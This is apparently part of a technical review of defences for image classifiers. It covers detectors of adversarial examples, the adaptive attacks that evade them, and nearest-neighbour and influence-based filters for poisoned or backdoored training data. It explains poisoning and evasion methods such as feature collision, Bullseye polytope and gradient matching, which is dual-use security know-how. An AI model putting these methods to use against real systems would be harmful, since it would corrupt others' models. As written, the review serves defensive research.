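| CIFAR-100, adaptive | 0.90 | 91.15 | 65.48 | 94.16 | 66.05 | 51.98 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 4.31 | 94.65 | 94.65 | 91.03 | 87.91 | 93.24 |
| SVHN, adaptive | 54.04 | 75.21 | 75.27 | 65.59 | 70.21 | 77.23 |

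On CIFAR-10, NNIF's accuracy falls by about one point. On SVHN it falls by 19 points, so the detector makes more than four times as many errors. On CIFAR-100 accuracy rises by almost six points, but it falls by almost nine if NNIF uses distances alone. The paper's main text gives only the CIFAR-10 result, and the other two are in the supplement.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the SVHN figure is low because the adaptive attack changed the prediction for only 46% of images, compared with 96% for the ordinary attack. The detector would then have faced only the hardest cases. The results for the Mahalanobis detector, which does not use neighbours, give this some support. It also lost 16 points on SVHN, although it gained slightly on CIFAR-10.

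However, this can't easily explain the whole drop. The adaptive attack seems to have produced at least twice as many undetected images in total as the ordinary attack, and succeeding on fewer and harder images would not have increased that total. If NNIF's errors were equally common on normal and attacked images, the ordinary attack fooled both the network and the detector in about 5% of attempts (95.7% × 5.35%), and the adaptive attack did so in about 11% (46.0% × 24.8%). If instead the false positive rate was 5% in both tests, with equal numbers of normal and attacked images, the share rose from about 5% to about 20%.

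The claim of robustness therefore fits the CIFAR-10 result but not the SVHN one, because an attack that fails half the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again with another image.

### Problems with the attack

The added reward draws the altered image towards a fixed set of examples, the ones that were helpful for the original image. But NNIF selects new helpful examples for each input, and once the prediction has changed from "dog" to "cat", most of them will be cats.

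In the earlier example with five training points, NNIF caught the altered dog image that stopped just past the boundary and missed the one that went further in among the cats. The helpful examples for the original photograph were dogs A and B, so rewarding the attack for staying near them would pull the altered image back towards the boundary, where NNIF works best. The adaptive attack may therefore have made some images easier to detect.

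This would help explain the odd result on CIFAR-100. Cohen and colleagues attribute the rise in NNIF's accuracy to the ranks, which the attack did not target. But DkNN uses neither influence nor ranks, and its accuracy also rose, by almost seven points. An attack that changes the prediction but keeps the image close to others of its original class will tend to produce neighbours whose labels disagree with the prediction, and DkNN counts these.

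Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack should ideally have followed the altered image's own neighbours. They used a fixed set of neighbours instead because they could not differentiate through the neighbour search.

The attack on NNIF is adapted from one that Carlini and Wagner (2017) used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* against a detector based on kernel density, which measures how closely the training examples of the predicted class surround an input's embedding. The original attack optimised the detector's own score, whereas the NNIF version optimises a sum of distances that the detector never computes.

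In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had already passed an adaptive test. A common fault in the earlier tests was to reuse an attack that had worked on a previous defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to optimise a quantity that doesn't reliably track the attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could fail.

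The high failure rate on SVHN is another sign that the attack was weak. The Carlini-Wagner attack penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit on their size. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attack with no such limit should always succeed, and that if it sometimes fails, it needs improvement.

A likely cause is that the attack balances its two goals poorly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste", where the attack uses so much of its allowed change to satisfy the detector that the network still classifies the image correctly. The added reward summed distances to 50 examples on SVHN but only five on CIFAR-100, where the attack failed less than 1% of the time. The datasets differ in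 other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Cohen and colleagues also don't say whether they refitted NNIF on the adaptive attack before testing NNIF against it. They may have, because they list the attack's success rate on the validation images, which they used elsewhere to fit the detectors. Refitting would have changed the defence after the attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack should come after the defence is complete, and that any later change to the defence calls for a new attack.

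The test leaves out the version of NNIF that uses all layers, which had the best scores on known attacks. That version might be harder to evade because an attacker would have to satisfy more conditions, but there is no evidence either way.

Cohen and colleagues report accuracy instead of AUC, and say they are following Carlini and Wagner. But Carlini and Wagner warn that accuracy alone is not enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or useless depending on its false positive rate. They recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

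### Do ranks make the detector harder to attack?

Most attacks follow gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would alter a score. A rank has no useful gradient because it stays the same while the distances change slightly, then jumps when two training examples swap places in the ordering. Cohen and colleagues argue that NNIF's use of ranks makes it harder to attack.

Their figures give little support to this. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, NNIF is no more accurate under the adaptive attack with ranks than without them. Ranks make a large difference only on CIFAR-100, where DkNN improved without them. Ranks depend entirely on distances, so an attack that brings an image closer to the right examples will usually improve those examples' ranks too.

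Experience with other defences is also discouraging. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients being missing, random or misleading. They circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially. Where part of a defence had no gradient, they used the gradient of a similar smooth function. This approximation was enough, although the attack often needed more iterations.

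Tramèr and colleagues tested a network designed so that its internal responses change in jumps. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack, or 50.0% when they also trained the network on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these to 0% and 0.16% by averaging gradients over many nearby points. They also note that attacks that use no gradients can work as well as gradient-based ones if run for long enough.

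A third case is closer to NNIF because the defence is a detector. The detector rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often each pair of values occurs, so its features also change in jumps. Its designers' best attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues used a smooth approximation to guide their attack and succeeded 98.8% of the time. They had replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network, so they tested the detector's features but not the complete defence.

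None of these defences used influence functions, which present an attacker with one further obstacle. NNIF's helpful examples depend on the input, so an attacker following NNIF exactly would have to recompute influence as the image changed. By the earlier estimate, 100 such recalculations would take about as much computation as training the network. This could deter casual attackers, but Athalye and colleagues do not accept limits on an attacker's computing power as evidence of robustness. Any method that speeds up NNIF would also speed up attacks on it.

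### What happened to earlier detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and checked whether the predictions agreed. It still caught 60% of the altered images in the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the quantity they were optimising was unsuitable, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. The published test of NNIF consists of a single attack.

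The kernel density detector is the most similar of the ten to NNIF, and Carlini and Wagner describe it as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier applied to a network's features. On CIFAR-10 it failed even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of adversarial images lay in denser regions than the original images. It did better on handwritten digits. The adaptive attack still evaded it, but the average size of the change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough that people can begin to notice it.

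Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on LID, but the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then found that LID misses adversarial images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Ma and colleagues had told them that LID was not meant as a defence.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four newer detectors. One of them feeds the network's internal activations to a second classifier, the way NNIF feeds distances to a logistic regression. The table shows how often attacks fooled both the network and the detector when the detector's false positive rate was 5%. The limit is the most an attack could change any pixel value.

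| What the detector checks | Original evaluation | New attack, 1% limit | New attack, 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to decoy patterns planted during training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Internal activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Disagreement between two related networks | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Rounded pixel differences | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Tramèr and colleagues offer one explanation for such failures. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either unusually close to a boundary between classes or classified with unusually high confidence, and detectors learn to recognise these traces. But an adaptive attacker can produce images that are typical in both respects. They demonstrated this on a detector that measures how much the class scores change when it adds noise to the input. When they made the class scores of altered images resemble those of normal images from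 another class, the detection rate fell from a reported 71.4% to 0%.

NNIF could have the same problem, because it works best near a decision boundary and its last-layer version can miss an altered image whose embedding is typical of its new class. NNIF might do better when it protects a network trained to resist adversarial examples, since, as Tramèr and colleagues note, imitating another class's scores is hard on such a network.

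### Keeping the detector secret

Wang and colleagues assume that the typical attacker knows nothing at all about the detector, beyond just lacking its parameters. They argue that attackers rarely see a detector's outputs and so can't easily build a copy of it. They think it is relatively rare for an attacker to gain access to the detector, for example through a compromised server or a dishonest employee.

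Secrecy makes attacks harder, but an attacker who knows the method can sometimes build a good enough substitute for the detector. Carlini and Wagner split a training set in half and trained one detector on each half. Images designed to evade the first detector also evaded the second 84% of the time, or 98% when the changes to the images were somewhat larger. For the kernel density detector on handwritten digits, the attacker needed only 5% of the data, none of which the defender had used. NNIF's method and code are public, so only the trained detector and perhaps the training data could remain secret.

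### Evaluations from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a stronger test of NNIF. Related detectors continue to fail in evaluations where the attacker optimises against their scores.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors in this way, including a simplified Mahalanobis detector and a logistic regression on the network's activations. They compared these detectors with their own method, in which a second network checks the first and trains on attacks designed to fool both. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each detector missed on three image datasets.

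| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, simplified | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Second network trained on adaptive attacks | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.55%, so it almost always rated attacked images as more normal than real ones. In the NNIF test, by contrast, Mahalanobis became slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed for a different detector. A good score against an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attack was designed for another detector.

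The second network did better because it had trained on adaptive attacks. Without that training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98%. Even with that training, the network missed more than half of the attacks. The protection did not carry over reliably to attacks that limit the overall (L2) size of the change. The network missed about 95% of those on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but 38% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test NNIF or any nearest-neighbour detector.

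*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector withstands an adaptive attack designed for it. The detector takes its embeddings from the same layer as NNIF, but it judges a batch of inputs instead of a single one. It measures how widely the batch's embeddings spread and how they respond to random noise, then compares both measurements with those from normal images.

If the detector tests inputs in batches, an attacker must make a whole group of images look normal together, which may be harder than disguising each one separately. Batches of ten were enough to detect some ordinary attacks almost every time. However, the detector can't tell which input in a batch is adversarial, and it may also react to harmless changes in the kind of images users submit.

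## Can nearest neighbours find poisoned training examples?

NNIF uses the training data as its standard of what is normal, so it depends on nobody having tampered with that data. Poisoning can therefore make an attack look normal. In the earlier example of a fish that the network classifies as a dog, the altered dog photographs are probably both the fish's nearest neighbours and its most helpful training examples, and NNIF treats this match as a sign of a normal input.

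A defender therefore has to examine the training examples themselves, usually without knowing the attacker's target. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Peri, Gupta and colleagues proposed checking whether each example's label agrees with its neighbours' labels.

### Voting on training labels

The Deep k-NN defence finds the most common label among each training example's *k* nearest neighbours in the embedding and discards the example if its own label is different. The defender then trains the network on the remaining examples. DkNN, despite its similar name, is a different method that checks test inputs.

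This may seem useless against clean-label poisoning, where a person would accept every label. It can work because the attack moves the poisons' embeddings. In a feature collision attack, the attacker starts from a base image *x*_b, such as a dog, and searches for a picture *x* that minimises

|*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*_t)|² + *β*|*x* − *x*_b|²

Here *φ*(*x*) is the embedding of *x*, and *x*_t is the target, the fish. The first term pulls the poison's embedding towards the fish's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the dog. Other fish usually have embeddings near the target's, so the poison ends up among fish but is still labelled "dog".

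Feature collision works poorly if the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. The convex polytope attack instead surrounds the target with *m* poisons, so that the target's embedding is a weighted average of theirs:

*φ*(*x*_t) = *c*₁*φ*(*x*₁) + … + *c*ₘ*φ*(*x*ₘ), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. If "dog" outscores "fish" at every poison, it must also outscore "fish" at any weighted average of the poisons, including the target. The attacker looks for poisons that do this on several substitute networks, hoping they will also work on the victim's network. These poisons, too, tend to lie among examples of the target's class.

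### How large should *k* be?

Suppose *m* poisons lie close together among examples of the target's class. Each poison has at most *m* − 1 other poisons among its *k* neighbours. If the remaining neighbours all belong to the target's class, they outvote the poisons when

*k* − (*m* − 1) > *m* − 1, which means *k* > 2(*m* − 1)

Peri and colleagues give the slightly more cautious rule *k* > 2*m*, which also works if an example counts as its own neighbour.

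In one of their experiments, five poisoned ship images surround a frog. In the worst case, each poison's nearest neighbours are the other four:

| *k* | Votes for "ship" | Votes for "frog" | Result for the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Kept |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Kept, because "ship" ties for first place |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | Discarded |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | Discarded |

The defender doesn't know *m* but can choose a large *k*. Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to one to two times the number of examples in the largest class. If *k* is much larger, the vote includes whole neighbouring classes and the defence discards too many clean images. In their tests, accuracy dropped sharply once *k* exceeded four times the class size.

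*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested the defence against a stronger attack. The convex polytope attack stops improving once the target is just inside the group of poisons. The stronger attack gives every poison the same weight, which pushes the target towards the centre, where it is more likely to stay surrounded on an unfamiliar network. The table shows each attack's success rate (%), averaged over eight networks.

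| *k* | Convex polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex polytope, 10 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.25 | 42.50 | 51.25 | 57.75 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 20.50 | 14.00 | 49.25 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 14.75 | 12.50 | 46.75 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 31.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 26.50 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The Bullseye attack works until *k* is about twice the number of poisons, as the derivation predicts. The convex polytope attack fails at a smaller *k* because its poisons are less often among one another's nearest neighbours. Even with *k* = 1, the defence removed an average of 4.28 of that attack's five poisons, so most of them had an image of another class as their nearest neighbour.

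### Results on CIFAR-10

To test Deep k-NN against feature collision attacks, Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 poisons and computed embeddings with a network trained only on clean images. With *k* = 5,000, the size of a CIFAR-10 class, Deep k-NN removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded after this filtering.

For comparison, an outlier filter that removed the 1% of each class farthest from the class centre caught only 395 poisons and stopped half of the attacks. It removed 50 images per class, enough to include every poison in a set, but about half of those it removed from the poisoned class were clean. An unusual dog image can also be far from the centre of its class, but its nearest neighbours are less likely to be mostly fish.

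The test against the convex polytope attack used 102 sets of five poisons and eight network architectures, two of which the attacker had not used to make the poisons. Each network had already trained on 48,000 images and then trained on another 500, 50 per class. With *k* = 50, Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisons and stopped every attack, but also discarded 4.3% of the clean images.

The outlier filter did nearly as well this time, removing 509 poisons, but it discarded 9.1% of the clean images. Its setting was favourable because it removed about five images per class and there were five poisons. When Aghakhani and colleagues used ten poisons and removed five images per class, the Bullseye attack still succeeded 37.5% of the time. Deep k-NN doesn't need as close a guess at the number of poisons.

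The defence's main drawback is that it also removes clean images. Against five Bullseye poisons, it removed about 26 images, so four in five were clean. This may be acceptable for images of common animals but could be harmful in a dataset where unusual examples matter most.

### When the target's class can't outvote the poisons

The rule for *k* assumes that the target's class has enough examples nearby. If the class has fewer examples than there are poisons, increasing *k* may never give it a majority. Aghakhani and colleagues found that in this case most poisons passed the vote and the attack remained effective. An attacker who can add many examples might therefore choose a target from a rare class.

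Peri and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem by reducing the number of frog images in the training data. With *k* = 100, the defence became less reliable once the frog class was less than 70% the size of each other class. Copying the frog images until the classes were the same size restored almost perfect protection, because each copy added a vote. Copying would also multiply the poisons' votes if the attacker hid them in a small class, but Peri and colleagues didn't test this.

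The defence also weakens if the target belongs to no training class. Suppose an attacker wants a network that was not trained on flowers to classify a flower as a ship. With five poisons and *k* = 10, each poison can get four "ship" votes from the other poisons. The remaining six votes may be split among several classes, so "ship" still wins. When Aghakhani and colleagues used flower photographs as targets, the Bullseye attack succeeded 66% of the time with *k* = 50. Stopping it completely required a *k* above 150 and the removal of more than 70 training images, 45 of them clean.

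### Backdoor examples that support one another

Backdoor examples can pass a neighbour vote for a different reason. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on 500 pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". A network trained on them learns to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed-limit sign. The altered pictures may then form a group in the embedding, where each one's nearest neighbours have the same wrong label. A larger *k* may not help, because training has also moved the group towards the real speed-limit signs.

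Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the group itself. The network gives both kinds of picture the label "speed limit", but it relies on different features: those of a speed-limit sign in one case, and those of a stop sign with a sticker in the other. Activation clustering uses this difference:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and compute an embedding for every training example.
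2. Separate the embeddings by class and reduce each to ten numbers.
3. Split each class into two clusters with *k*-means, which groups each embedding with the nearer of two centres.
4. Decide whether either cluster contains poisons.

The last step is necessary because the method always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. One clue is their relative size, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split about 85/15. Retraining without one cluster and then classifying its contents is slower but more reliable. A network trained without the stickered pictures will usually classify them as stop signs.

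Chen and colleagues identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews when 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits was only 58.6% accurate at 10%, so the separation between poisoned and clean examples comes mainly from what the network has learnt.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same grouping without splitting each class in two. For each label, they subtract the average embedding and find the direction *v* in which the embeddings vary most. Each example's score is the square of its position along that direction:

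score = ((embedding − average embedding) · *v*)²

They remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. To see why this works, suppose a share *ε* of a class is poisoned and the poisons' average embedding is a distance *d* from that of the clean examples. The poisons then add *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this added variance is much larger than the ordinary variance, *v* points roughly along this line and the poisons get high scores.

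Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable, apart from a small share of each, if *d*² is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. The guarantee requires rarer poisons to be farther from the clean examples, with *d* at least 7.7*σ* for 10% poison and 24.5*σ* for 1%. The method may also work at shorter distances.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added mislabelled backdoor images equal to 5% or 10% of a class. In most tests, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after filtering. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Their filter removes 1.5 times the assumed share of poison from every class, so at 5% it discards about 3,750 images to find 250 poisoned ones.

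Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need the poisons to stand apart from the rest of their class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 that left poisoned and clean examples too mixed for activation clustering to separate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the method flagged was poisoned, even though it was given the class to search.

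### Which network should compute the embeddings?

A network trained on poisoned data may be unreliable for detecting the poisoned examples. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels and leaves the training images unaltered. They scored each training example by the share of its nearest neighbours with a different label, the same idea as Deep k-NN. They then changed only the network that computed the embeddings. The AUC here measures how well the score separates wrongly labelled examples from the rest, for an attack meant to make dogs with the trigger be classified as cats.

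| Network that computes the embeddings | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder that has never seen these labels | 96.7% |
| Trained on the correct labels | 99.5% |

The first network has learnt to fit the wrong labels, so it represents the mislabelled dogs more like cats, and their labels now match those of their neighbours. A defender wouldn't have the third network, because training it requires the correct labels, and a defender with those wouldn't need the test. These results help explain why Deep k-NN did so well in the original experiments, where the network computing the embeddings had already learnt from clean images.

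Activation clustering, by contrast, needs the poisoned network's own embeddings. Within the attacker's chosen class, its AUC was 90.3% with those embeddings but only 12.2% with DINOv2's. The method relies on finding a group that forms because the poisoned network has learnt the attack, which DINOv2 has not.

An independent encoder may not suit clean-label poisoning either. Feature collision alters an image of a dog so that the victim's network represents it like a fish, but a very different encoder might still represent it as a dog. Its nearest neighbours would be dogs, so the vote would keep the poisoned image. Dey and Islam tested mislabelled examples, so their results don't show which encoder is best for detecting clean-label attacks.

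When poisoned examples have wrong labels, a detector that uses a good encoder can delete far fewer clean images. In an attack that made a network classify trucks as deer, activation clustering deleted 8,630 clean images to catch 90% of the poisons, and spectral signatures deleted 11,145. Comparing each image's DINOv2 embedding with the class centres caught the same share of poisons and deleted only 69 clean images.

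### Poisons made to look ordinary

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that clean-label poisons lie on or near the normal data, which can defeat simple label checks and basic spectral filters. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, retested Deep k-NN with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and *k* equal to the class size. They included gradient matching, an attack in which the poisons change the network's parameters in the direction that helps misclassify the target, without needing to be moved next to the target. The limit in the table is the most an attacker could change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

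| Attack and limit | Poisons found, out of 500 | Attack success without defence | Attack success with Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 34 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision, 22 | 115 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye, 8 | 65 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye, 22 | 219 | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 19 | 75% | 10% |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 56 | 100% | 5% |

The defence found far fewer poisons than it had in 2019. The original feature collision attack penalised large changes but set no fixed limit on them. Under a strict limit, most poisons probably stay close enough to their own class to pass the vote. This would also explain why the defence found more poisons when the limit was looser.

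Even so, most attacks stopped working. Removing only 65 of the 500 Bullseye poisons cut the success rate from 100% to 20%. The poisons nearest the target may contribute most to the attack and also be the easiest to find, though Han and colleagues didn't test this. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so differences of five or ten points mean little.

Activation clustering was less consistent. Han and colleagues tested it on four clean-label backdoors, each poisoning 10% of one class. It reduced Narcissus's success rate from 91% to 4%, but the other three still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time, almost as often as with no defence.

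Deep k-NN also gives uneven results outside image classification. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) tested it on Android malware detection and found that it helped only two types of model, a linear classifier and a neural network. It made a random forest miss more malware even when the data wasn't poisoned.

Poisoned examples that resemble clean data can be less effective. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict numbers, such as house prices. Their attacker keeps poisons close to the clean data and compensates by adding more of them. Three established defences often made predictions worse than no defence, partly because they discarded genuine data. These defences look for large errors or unusual gradients instead of distant neighbours, but like nearest-neighbour methods, they rely on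 poisons being outliers.

How much an attack weakens when it has to evade a nearest-neighbour check depends on the classes. Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel while at least half of their neighbours in the DINOv2 embedding already had the new label. They found 265 dog images that could be relabelled as cats this way, but no truck images that could be relabelled as deer. When they restricted the truck attack to labels that would pass this test, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2%.

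The neighbour test was harder to evade than the comparison with class centres, which had performed better against ordinary attacks. When an attacker chose wrong labels to evade the class-centre test, that test caught 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test caught 58.5%.

Similarity is much more informative if the defender has confirmed a few poisons. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts with 20 images verified as clean and two verified as poisoned. It uses an encoder trained on a separate dataset to compare every other training image with these 22, and estimates the probability of poisoning from a weighted average in which more similar images count more. In the same tests where Deep k-NN found 19 to 219 poisons, SAGE found at least 480 on average and discarded roughly 270 to 510 clean images.

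SAGE checks whether an image resembles known poisons, not whether its label fits, so it can find clean-label poisons whose neighbours share their label. However, someone must first identify the poisons used for comparison, and professional inspectors miss most clean-label poisons by eye. Han and colleagues also note that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, but they have not yet tested this.

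## Can influence estimates find poisoned examples and the inputs they target?

Nearest-neighbour defences miss poisons that sit among ordinary examples of their own class. Influence estimates might still find them, because they measure how an example affects the model rather than how close it is to other examples. A defender with no particular target in mind can measure each training example's influence on itself. Tracing a suspicious prediction back to the training data has worked much better against poisoning, but the defender must first have a prediction to suspect.

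### Self-influence and wrong labels

Self-influence is the estimated influence of a training example on its own loss. The formula is the usual one with the same example in both places:

self-influence = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Giving a training example more weight normally lowers the model's loss on that example, so the example's influence on its own loss is negative, and researchers rank examples by the size of this influence. A large value means that the model has to change a lot to fit the example because the rest of the data does little to help fit it.

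With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian and only the last layer's weights, the size of a point's self-influence is its squared error times the squared length of its embedding. Point A in the earlier three-point example, at (1.1, 0), had an error of 0.100, so the size is about 0.012. With the wrong label, its error would be 0.900 and the size about 0.98, roughly 80 times as large.

This makes self-influence useful for finding accidental labelling errors. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked MNIST digits with their original labels by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Some of the 3s looked more like 8s.

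*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared self-influence with three scores that combine a training example's influence on many clean validation examples. Self-influence was best at finding randomly changed labels. It did worse when wrong labels were rarer or confined to one class, and in poisoning they are usually both.

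None of the four scores could find groups of foreign images. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures of clothing to CIFAR-10 under one of its existing labels. The network learnt to classify these pictures with 100% accuracy, and no score separated them from the clean data. The study excluded deliberate attacks, but a group of similar pictures with the same wrong label closely resembles a backdoor.

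A poisoned example that the model has fitted well has low self-influence for two reasons. First, its error is small and the formula squares it, so an error of 0.001 contributes a factor of one in a million. Second, other poisoned examples resemble it, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an example resembling many others has low self-influence because they also reduce its loss. If 500 stop signs with stickers are labelled "speed limit", removing one barely changes the model.

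Unusual examples may be easier to find before the model has fitted them. On one tabular dataset, Myrtakis and colleagues could use self-influence to identify every example of a rare class after the first pass through the data, but not after later passes.

### Adding up influence during training

TracIn measures influence over the whole of training. In its ideal form, a training example's influence on a test input is the total fall in the loss on that input during the steps that used the example. If each step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up to the total fall in that loss over training.

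Computing this directly would require knowing the test input before training starts, so the practical version uses an approximation. A training step on *z* with learning rate *η* moves the parameters by −*η*∇*L*(*z*). The test loss therefore falls by about *η* times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products at checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

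TracIn = sum over checkpoints of *η* × (∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(test))

In TracIn, positive scores mark helpful examples. The method needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. If the training set contains two copies of an image, deleting one has little effect, so an influence function, which estimates the effect of deletion, assigns little influence to either. TracIn assigns influence to both, which helps against poisons because they usually come in groups.

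*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which 10% of the training images had wrong labels. The top 20% of images ranked by self-influence contained more than 80% of the wrong labels with TracIn but less than half with influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer. The network ended training with 99.6% accuracy on this data, so it had learnt nearly all the wrong labels. That probably put influence functions at a disadvantage, since they use only the final model.

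### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that even TracIn can miss obvious poisons. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "aeroplane". These networks classified every test zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten zeros almost at random, calling about half of them aeroplanes. The 150 planted images were therefore almost entirely responsible for the poisoned networks' predictions on zeros.

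An influence estimator should rank those images highest for a test image of a zero. Across 30 networks, none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked them in the top five, and influence functions ranked frogs as the most influential.

The model learned the planted images so easily that their typical loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the clean images. A low loss brings a small gradient, so every estimator that multiplies by the training gradient gives these images low scores, as with the closely fitted neighbour described earlier. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It affects TracIn less than it affects influence functions, because TracIn includes checkpoints at which the loss was still high.

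Their correction, which they call renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, it gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

GAS = sum over checkpoints of *η* × (∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(test)) / (|∇*L*(*z*)| |∇*L*(test)|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

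In an example two-class model, training changes only the last layer. The target and a poison P both have the embedding (0, 1). A clean example C, on which the model has a large error, has the embedding (3, 1). P and C both have the label that the model predicts for the target. Each gradient is the error times the embedding, and the learning rate is 1.

| | Error on target | Error on P | Error on C | Dot product, P | Dot product, C | Cosine, P | Cosine, C |
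|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.0100 | 0.0450 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.0030 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Total | | | | 0.0101 | 0.0480 | 2.00 | 0.63 |

TracIn gives C almost five times P's score, although P has the same embedding as the target. GAS instead gives P about three times C's score.

The example also shows that GAS can closely resemble a nearest-neighbour search. Renormalisation removes the size of the error, so the last layer of a two-class model contributes only the cosine between the embeddings, with a sign that depends on the labels. Any further information in GAS comes from the gradients of earlier layers and the history of training.

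In the test with handwritten zeros, renormalisation improved all four estimators, and their five highest-ranked images were consistently zeros afterwards. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons, and recall is the share of poisons that are flagged. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of poisons in the data, here 0.015. The largest improvement was 25-fold, and GAS had the highest score.

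Renormalisation also helped on clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the highest-ranked training images for a test image, retrained, and counted how often the new networks misclassified it. At every removal rate, using the renormalised rankings caused at least as many misclassifications on average as using the original ones. This is direct evidence that the renormalised rankings identify groups of examples that jointly affect a prediction.

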